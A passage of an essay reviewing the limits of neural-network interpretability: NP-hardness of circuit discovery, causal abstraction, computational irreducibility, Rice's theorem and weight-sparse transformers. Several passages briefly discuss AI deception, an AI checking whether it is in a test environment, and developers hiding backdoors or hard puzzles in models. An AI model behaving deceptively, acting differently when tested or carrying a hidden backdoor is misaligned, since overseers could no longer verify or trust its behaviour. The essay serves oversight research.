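The new method's running time is far from polynomial. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that P versus NP therefore remains open, but that researchers have to revise the bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The NP-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues still stand because they did not rely on it.

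Their results about shallow networks and tiny circuits use a second assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that Clique cannot be solved by a method like the one with 2ᵏ possibilities. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so the refutation of the hypothesis removes one reason to believe the assumption but does not show that the assumption is false.

Ramaswamy's paper on biological circuits is more open to objection. Ramaswamy imagines an experimenter who can silence or stimulate any neurons in an animal, record all of them and consult a complete connectome. The experimenter might ask six questions, such as which neurons form the smallest set sufficient for a behaviour, or which belong to every sufficient set. Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, any general method for answering any one of these questions will need exponentially many experiments in some cases.

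The word "exponentially" is too strong, because P ≠ NP excludes only polynomial-time methods. An exponential bound would have needed something like the hypothesis that has now been refuted. Applying a limit on computing time to the number of experiments also assumes that the experimenter can quickly work out which experiment to do next. An experimenter with unlimited time to think might need only a few well-chosen experiments. The argument still gives a strong reason to doubt that any practical procedure works for every possible nervous system.

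Ramaswamy also makes a simpler point that needs no unproved assumption. Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, and a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so someone who did one experiment a second for eighty years could test only one neuron in forty. Most of the animals Ramaswamy considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lifespans. However, finding a quasi-minimal circuit in a brain the size of a human's would take only about 40 experiments.

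Time is much less of a constraint for artificial networks, because researchers can copy them and run many tests at once, but NP-hardness still applies. Adolfi and colleagues object to the common belief that complete access makes a network easy to reverse engineer. They are right that quicker tests don't help much when the number of tests grows faster than any polynomial. But this only matters if the questions researchers need to answer, on the networks they study, require that many tests.

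### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network, assuming P ≠ NP. A fast method might still work on almost every network people train. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard, even for very small networks, yet engineers train networks with billions of weights. They succeed because they need good weights rather than the best ones, and because real data are not chosen to make training hard.

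Similarly, researchers who look for circuits often don't need to find the smallest one. Nobody knows whether the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement are the smallest possible set, but the circuit still works well.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Different methods often produce different circuits, and many of these are not faithful. One would expect this if the underlying problem were hard, but also if researchers had simply made different choices, such as what value to give a removed neuron. The experiments show that current methods are unreliable, but they are far from showing that trained networks are among the worst cases.

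Computational hardness matters more when approximate answers are not enough. To disable a dangerous ability with certainty, one would want a set of neurons that includes part of every circuit that can produce it, so that no backup could take over. Finding a small set like this is NP-hard, and Adolfi and colleagues found no good way to approximate it. Hardness also matters more if someone is hiding something. *Hard to Explain* (2024) explains that any Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations, can be converted into an artificial neural network in polynomial time. A malicious developer could therefore build a hard puzzle into a model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the hardness results but still pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which is reasonable if those guarantees are weaker than the ones needed in these worst cases.

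### More than one explanation

A search for a circuit can also find too many. For example, if the two-unit network that computes the distance between x and y receives only 0 and 1 as inputs, unit A is active for (1, 0) and unit B for (0, 1), so the network detects whether the inputs differ. Suppose the network instead has three copies of each unit and outputs 1 whenever any copy is active. Any set with at least one copy of A, at least one copy of B and the output unit is then a sufficient circuit. There are seven ways to choose the copies of A and seven to choose the copies of B, which makes 49 sufficient circuits, and the nine with only one copy of each are minimal.

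The output unit also has two descriptions, "A or B" and "exactly one of A and B", because no input activates both. That makes 98 explanations for a network with seven units, and all of them predict every output correctly.

Interventions help researchers choose between competing explanations. If a researcher forces A and B on together, the output is still 1, so "exactly one" is wrong. A description that mentions all three copies of each unit covers all 49 circuits. A fuller explanation like this resolves some apparent disagreements between explanations.

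Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network, a method called causal abstraction. They propose a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Then they replace the activations that supposedly hold one variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This method is stricter than comparing outputs alone because it tests the intermediate steps.

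*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that how strict a test causal abstraction is depends on which mappings are allowed. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, causal abstraction becomes vacuous, because nearly any algorithm can be made to fit the network.

For example, suppose someone claims that the distance network cubes both inputs, takes the cube roots and then finds the distance. A mapping converts an input of 5 into 125. To test the claim on (5, 3), a researcher replaces the first variable's value, 125, with its value for (9, 1), which is 729. The mapping translates 729 back into an input of 9, and the network outputs 6, as the algorithm predicts. The claim will pass every test of this kind, even though only the mapping cubes the inputs.

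The problem also arises in practice. The paper reports that non-linear mappings reach interchange accuracies of over 80% in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing.

Most work on causal abstraction avoids this by allowing only linear mappings, which would reject the cubes. But this assumes that networks represent things linearly, and it may miss anything they represent in another way. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. It is serious for anyone who treats a good fit as proof, but less so for someone who uses controls, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. If an algorithm fits a trained network much better than it fits a random network under the same kind of mapping, then the fit is partly due to the trained network.

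Even an unlimited mapping cannot recover information that a layer discards. In the original distance network, (5, 3) and (10, 8) both give A = 2 and B = 0, so no mapping from A and B can determine the larger input.

### When are two explanations the same?

A long list of explanations is less worrying if most of them are the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. "A or B" and "B or A" should pass this test. "The larger number minus the smaller" and "the sum of two one-sided differences" always give the same result, but they should fail the test because a network that implements the first has to represent the larger number somewhere.

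Sun and Toneva use this idea to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing it down. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence based on how similar the networks' representations are, and try the method on transformers. The method could sort many explanations into a few groups that really differ, but more than one group might remain, so it doesn't settle whether Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that each network has a single correct explanation.

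For many purposes, an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. If two explanations agree about every intervention an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. Having more than one explanation is a more serious problem for someone who wants to rule out a behaviour such as deception. If two explanations fit all the evidence equally well, but one allows deception on some untested input, the evidence does not rule deception out.

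### Computational irreducibility

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without simulating every moment in between. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to follow its rules step by step. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* connects this idea to machine learning and biological evolution. In a passage that Dean Ball quotes in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Wolfram writes that we cannot expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained network does.

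*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, uses irreducibility to argue against interpretability research. It compares advanced AI systems to ecosystems, in which many parts interact with one another and with a changing environment. It argues that because such systems are irreducible, running them is more informative than studying their internals. In its view, only simplified models can make reliable predictions about new situations, and these predictions will be limited. For example, ecologists may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The essay recommends simple safety measures, such as restricting what an AI can do.

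This argument assumes that language models are irreducible, but nobody has shown this for any particular model. The essay calls it plausible, by analogy with living things. Even if the analogy holds, the conclusion is narrower than it seems. Running a language model for one more word takes little compute, and researchers rarely study its circuits to avoid running it. They want to know why it produced the word, or whether it would ever do something dangerous.

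Irreducibility also doesn't rule out the coarser predictions that the essay's critics had in mind, such as whether a model is deceptive. One commenter imagined finding a computation that checks whether the AI is still in a test environment, then changing its result to see what the AI does. Another pointed out that people predict each other quite well from goals, habits and knowledge, although human brains are presumably irreducible too. The author agreed that knowing someone's intentions is very useful, but doubted that researchers could read intentions reliably from internal data.

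A third reader thought the author had switched between predictions that are likely to hold and predictions that are guaranteed to hold. Among the sciences, only fundamental physics offers guaranteed predictions. Chemists often predict new cases well and ecologists often don't, and it is hard to know in advance which of them interpretability researchers will resemble. This seems the best reply because it treats predictability as a matter of degree, whereas calling a system irreducible suggests that a system is either predictable or not.

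Wolfram's own account is also less pessimistic than the arguments others base on it. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that allow shortcuts. Multiplication is not irreducible, but it illustrates the principle. Working out 7,919 × 6,543 takes some effort, while seeing that the answer ends in 7 is easy. According to Wolfram, brains cope with the world by finding such pockets, and the concepts people have words for correspond to some of them. He expects neural networks to have found many others, perhaps millions, that no human language has names for. If he is right, networks have a structure that people could study, though describing it might require new concepts.

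### Rice's theorem

Some critics of AI companies argue from Rice's 1953 theorem that no interpretability tool could ever guarantee how a powerful AI will behave. The theorem concerns programs in any language that can express every possible computation. If some of these programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, then no single procedure can always correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

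The proof shows how general the theorem is. Suppose you had a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". For any program P, you could write another that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P stops. Your procedure could therefore tell you whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

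However, an overseer doesn't need a procedure that works for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, and programmers routinely write them. For example, one can prove that the two-unit network's output is never negative. Legg's theorem about prediction is limited in a similar way, because it concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

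The theorem also doesn't apply to a language model that reads a prompt of limited length and produces one word. Such a model always stops after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice this would take too long, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. This is a problem of time, like the ones Adolfi and colleagues study, and a mathematical argument can sometimes avoid it by covering all the cases at once.

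The theorem is more relevant to AI agents that can run indefinitely and write to unlimited storage, because such agents as a class can carry out any computation. Even for them, it rules out only a checker that always gives a correct yes or no. A checker that can also answer "don't know" can be right every time it says yes or no, and an overseer could refuse to run any agent the checker doesn't approve. Whether such a checker would ever approve a useful agent depends on how the agent is built.

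## Could a capable system be built to be easier to read?

In most interpretability research, engineers train a network to perform well and other people then try to decipher it. An overseer who has to approve an AI agent would have an easier job if its builders had made it readable from the start. That may be possible if the opacity comes from deep learning, since another method might avoid it. But if the opacity comes from the task, any system that does the task equally well will be about as hard to read.

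### Giant inscrutable matrices

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI. He wrote that graphs of a model's attention don't help someone who needs to know whether it is planning to kill people. He also complained that the concepts behind the numbers are probably too alien to translate into human thinking. A more readable format would address the first complaint but not the second.

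It is less clear what Yudkowsky would have used instead. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) imagines an elegant program whose careful comments explain how it forms beliefs and makes decisions.

One reply, from 2023, is that intelligence may require something like a neural network, and that networks made of matrices are the easiest kind to study. Every clever animal has a brain made of huge numbers of similar, connected cells. Programmers also spent decades writing specialised software for tasks such as translation and image recognition, and fairly simple neural networks then overtook it within a few years. Artificial neurons that fired at irregular times, as brain cells do, would be harder to follow than matrices, and in a network made of physical components, just measuring the strength of a connection could be a major task. On this view, the remaining difficulty comes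 from the training data. A system that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to cope with everything people write about, so it would be hard to interpret no matter what it was made of.

Animal brains are weaker evidence than they seem that capable systems must be hard to read, because evolution has to work in small steps and with living tissue. For the same reason, the fact that animals have legs rather than wheels doesn't show that legs are the best way to travel over flat ground. The history of chess programs suggests that readable methods can go a long way. For years people wrote the rules these programs used to judge positions, and the programs played well. Neural networks later replaced those rules, which shows that networks were the quicker route to strong play but not that they were the only route.

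Even if a readable equivalent of a network exists, someone still has to find it. For example, one can convert any ReLU network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that gives the same output as the network for every input. The tree may be extremely large, and people trying to build it without starting from the network might never have succeeded.

### Labels and tyres

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, doubts that the traditional alternatives to neural networks are any easier to interpret. A typical causal model has a node for the season, with arrows to "rain" and "sprinkler". Both have arrows to "wet pavement", which has an arrow to "slippery pavement". Anyone can read this diagram, but the computation doesn't use the words, so replacing them with random strings would not change how the model works.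 The same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect their sleep, and how sleep affects their work. Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and that this is no easier for an unlabelled node than for a neuron.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought that the title went too far, because the comparison depends on size. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the first is clearly easier to interpret, but nobody can interpret either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

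Wentworth's argument overlooks the information in an unlabelled diagram's missing arrows. The diagram has no arrow from the first node to the last, so even a reader who doesn't know what the nodes represent can tell that the first affects the last only through the nodes in between. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit in one layer affects every unit in the next, so a reader can rule out almost nothing from the wiring alone.

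In the comments on Wyeth's essay, Byrnes made a related argument about whether the source code of a more readable AI would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". If it did, the code would be impossibly long and complicated, because the world is. For example, some tyres are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. If it didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a model Yudkowsky considers inscrutable. Lillicrap and Kording made the same distinction between a compact learning rule and what it learns.

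Wyeth expects even an elegant algorithm to become unreadable as it learns. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that has learned a great deal may also look like noise to an observer. Wyeth also appeals to Legg's theorem, but calls the whole argument intuitive speculation.

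Real networks are far from this limit, as the distilled image classifiers show. Compression is also partly a choice. A novel and its zipped version contain the same story, but only the larger file is readable. By analogy, a readable AI might have to be much larger than an unreadable one, but it could contain the same knowledge.

### Vast contents, readable format

Another participant in this debate imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand in well-organised code. It runs a chess engine when a user wants to play chess, and it has a routine for poetry that checks whether words rhyme. It also has a list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changes this entry to Canada, penguins start to appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The list is too long for anyone to read in full, but a person could look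 up any entry, change it and predict roughly what would happen.

This answers part of Byrnes's question, because even a vast amount of information can be stored in a readable format, as in a telephone directory. Nobody could write such a program by hand, so the open question is whether a learning algorithm could produce one. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think he hoped for an algorithm like this, which would store each concept in a known format and use it in a known way.

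Others would accept an unreadable model of the world if the part that sets the AI's goals and makes its decisions were separate and readable. Before large language models, many theorists assumed that advanced AI would have such a part, but language models turned out to mix knowledge and decision-making in the same weights. Even with a clean separation, reading the goals would not be enough to understand the AI, because goals have to refer to things in the world. An AI designed to protect people needs a concept of a person, and that concept would be in the unreadable part. An AI with a perfectly clear goal of making paperclips could also do very strange things if its world model implied that it was in a simulation whose owners would make real paperclips in return for some favour.

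A more general argument for readable designs comes from computer security. Programmers can easily avoid putting a backdoor in their own code, but it is very hard to prove that someone else's compiled program has none. Security engineers therefore restrict how people build a system instead of relying on checking it afterwards. In terms of Rice's theorem, they give up on judging every possible program and stick to a class they can judge.

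This argument is sound, but the restriction has to make the trained system itself easier to read without making it useless. Wyeth points out that a short algorithm with a clear objective isn't enough, since a language model is first trained to predict the next token, and nobody can tell from that objective what goals the trained model will have.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried such a restriction at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron could then read from only a handful of the residual stream's roughly 2,000 channels, which makes the network less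 likely to spread a concept over many units.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it while every other node was frozen at its average activation. (A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream.) They required an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits they found in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

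One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer contains a neuron that is active on either kind of opening mark and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it sets the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 used here, so a researcher could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing in advance what it was for.

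A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that channel over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that using an average would make it easy to cause errors. If the threshold were 0.15, the model would correctly classify a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, which has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one, which has an average of 0.1. But if the nested list grew to 40 tokens, its average would drop to 0.05 and the model would treat it as flat. In tests, long lists did cause this error in the full model, and adding unmatched brackets in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

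This is the best evidence in the paper, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had seen. But the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the other one. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more connections, to simplify the description. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

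*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the new circuits with a well-known one that researchers found in an ordinary language model in 2022. The explanation of that earlier circuit, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, involved over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the neurons. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, Gao acknowledges in the same essay that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much less readable than those in the chosen circuits.

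The sixteenfold difference in circuit size bears on the dispute over matrices. The sparse and dense models predicted the same kind of data equally well, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Some of the opacity of ordinary networks must come from how people build and train them. This also fits Pope's guess that brains are easier to read because their cells have few connections. But it's a modest test of the claim about the domain, because Python is far narrower than all human writing, and part of the training data was especially simple and repetitive code.

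### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the extraction method could also find circuits that the model did not use.

In one test, the model had to supply the pronoun in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori then changed the task to a nonsensical one, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of the answers right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The method had assembled the nonsensical behaviour from parts of the model that do not normally produce it.

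Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Because the two names always had opposite genders, a circuit could produce the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have relied on the first name. Yet many of the extracted circuits relied only on the second, so they were simple and readable but gave a false explanation of how the model worked.

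Drori blames the extraction method and says the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their averages, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is less open to this objection, since predictions based on it held in the full model. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness, such as swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing.

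Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and asked when each single weight matters. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. Then they put the weight back only where the rule applied and calculated

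recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

Here L_full is the intact model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, while restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply could recover no more than 25%. The rule could also apply to at most half of all tokens. The researchers counted a weight only if its rule passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

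| Model | Weights set to zero | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | About 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | None | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The share of readable weights is more than six times as high in the sparse one as in the other. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models have no reliable rule, and a rule only specifies when a weight matters, not what it does.

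Sparsity may also help less in other kinds of network. In one comparison of image models, circuits in the sparse models had about 2.5 times fewer connections than those in the dense models. But the sparse models had at least as large a share of their units active, and their individual units were no more selective.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser generally shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. They could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by enlarging the matrices while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, since the network then has more places to put each connection. This supports the comparison with the zipped novel, in which the readable version takes up more space. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues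 still described this as a challenge.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model took a month to train, an equally capable sparse one would take 8 to 83 years on the same hardware. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

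Better training methods could reduce the extra computation, but some of it is due to the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion by other means. Non-zero weights scattered through a matrix don't form regular blocks. If the chip processes the whole matrix anyway, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications in the sparsest models are by zero. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, so Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

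Milder restrictions reduce performance less. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that models with 75% of their weights set to zero still did well on their tasks, but such models have 250 times as many connections as those that keep one weight in 1,000. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from an existing model and makes only its attention sparse, which reduces the number of components involved in particular behaviours. These methods are more practical for large models, but neither has produced a whole network that people can read.

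At current prices, nobody is going to build a leading AI system this way. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many as the largest sparse models that remain readable. A company that accepted a hundredfold increase in costs would quickly fall behind its competitors. Gao and colleagues hope instead to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

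The researchers also propose training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one, perhaps only for an important area such as deception. Layers called bridges translate activations between the two models. In a first test, the researchers took a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

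These tests changed one simple feature at a time in a dense model with four layers. When Gao announced the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need AI to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training would then produce a very large circuit with readable parts.
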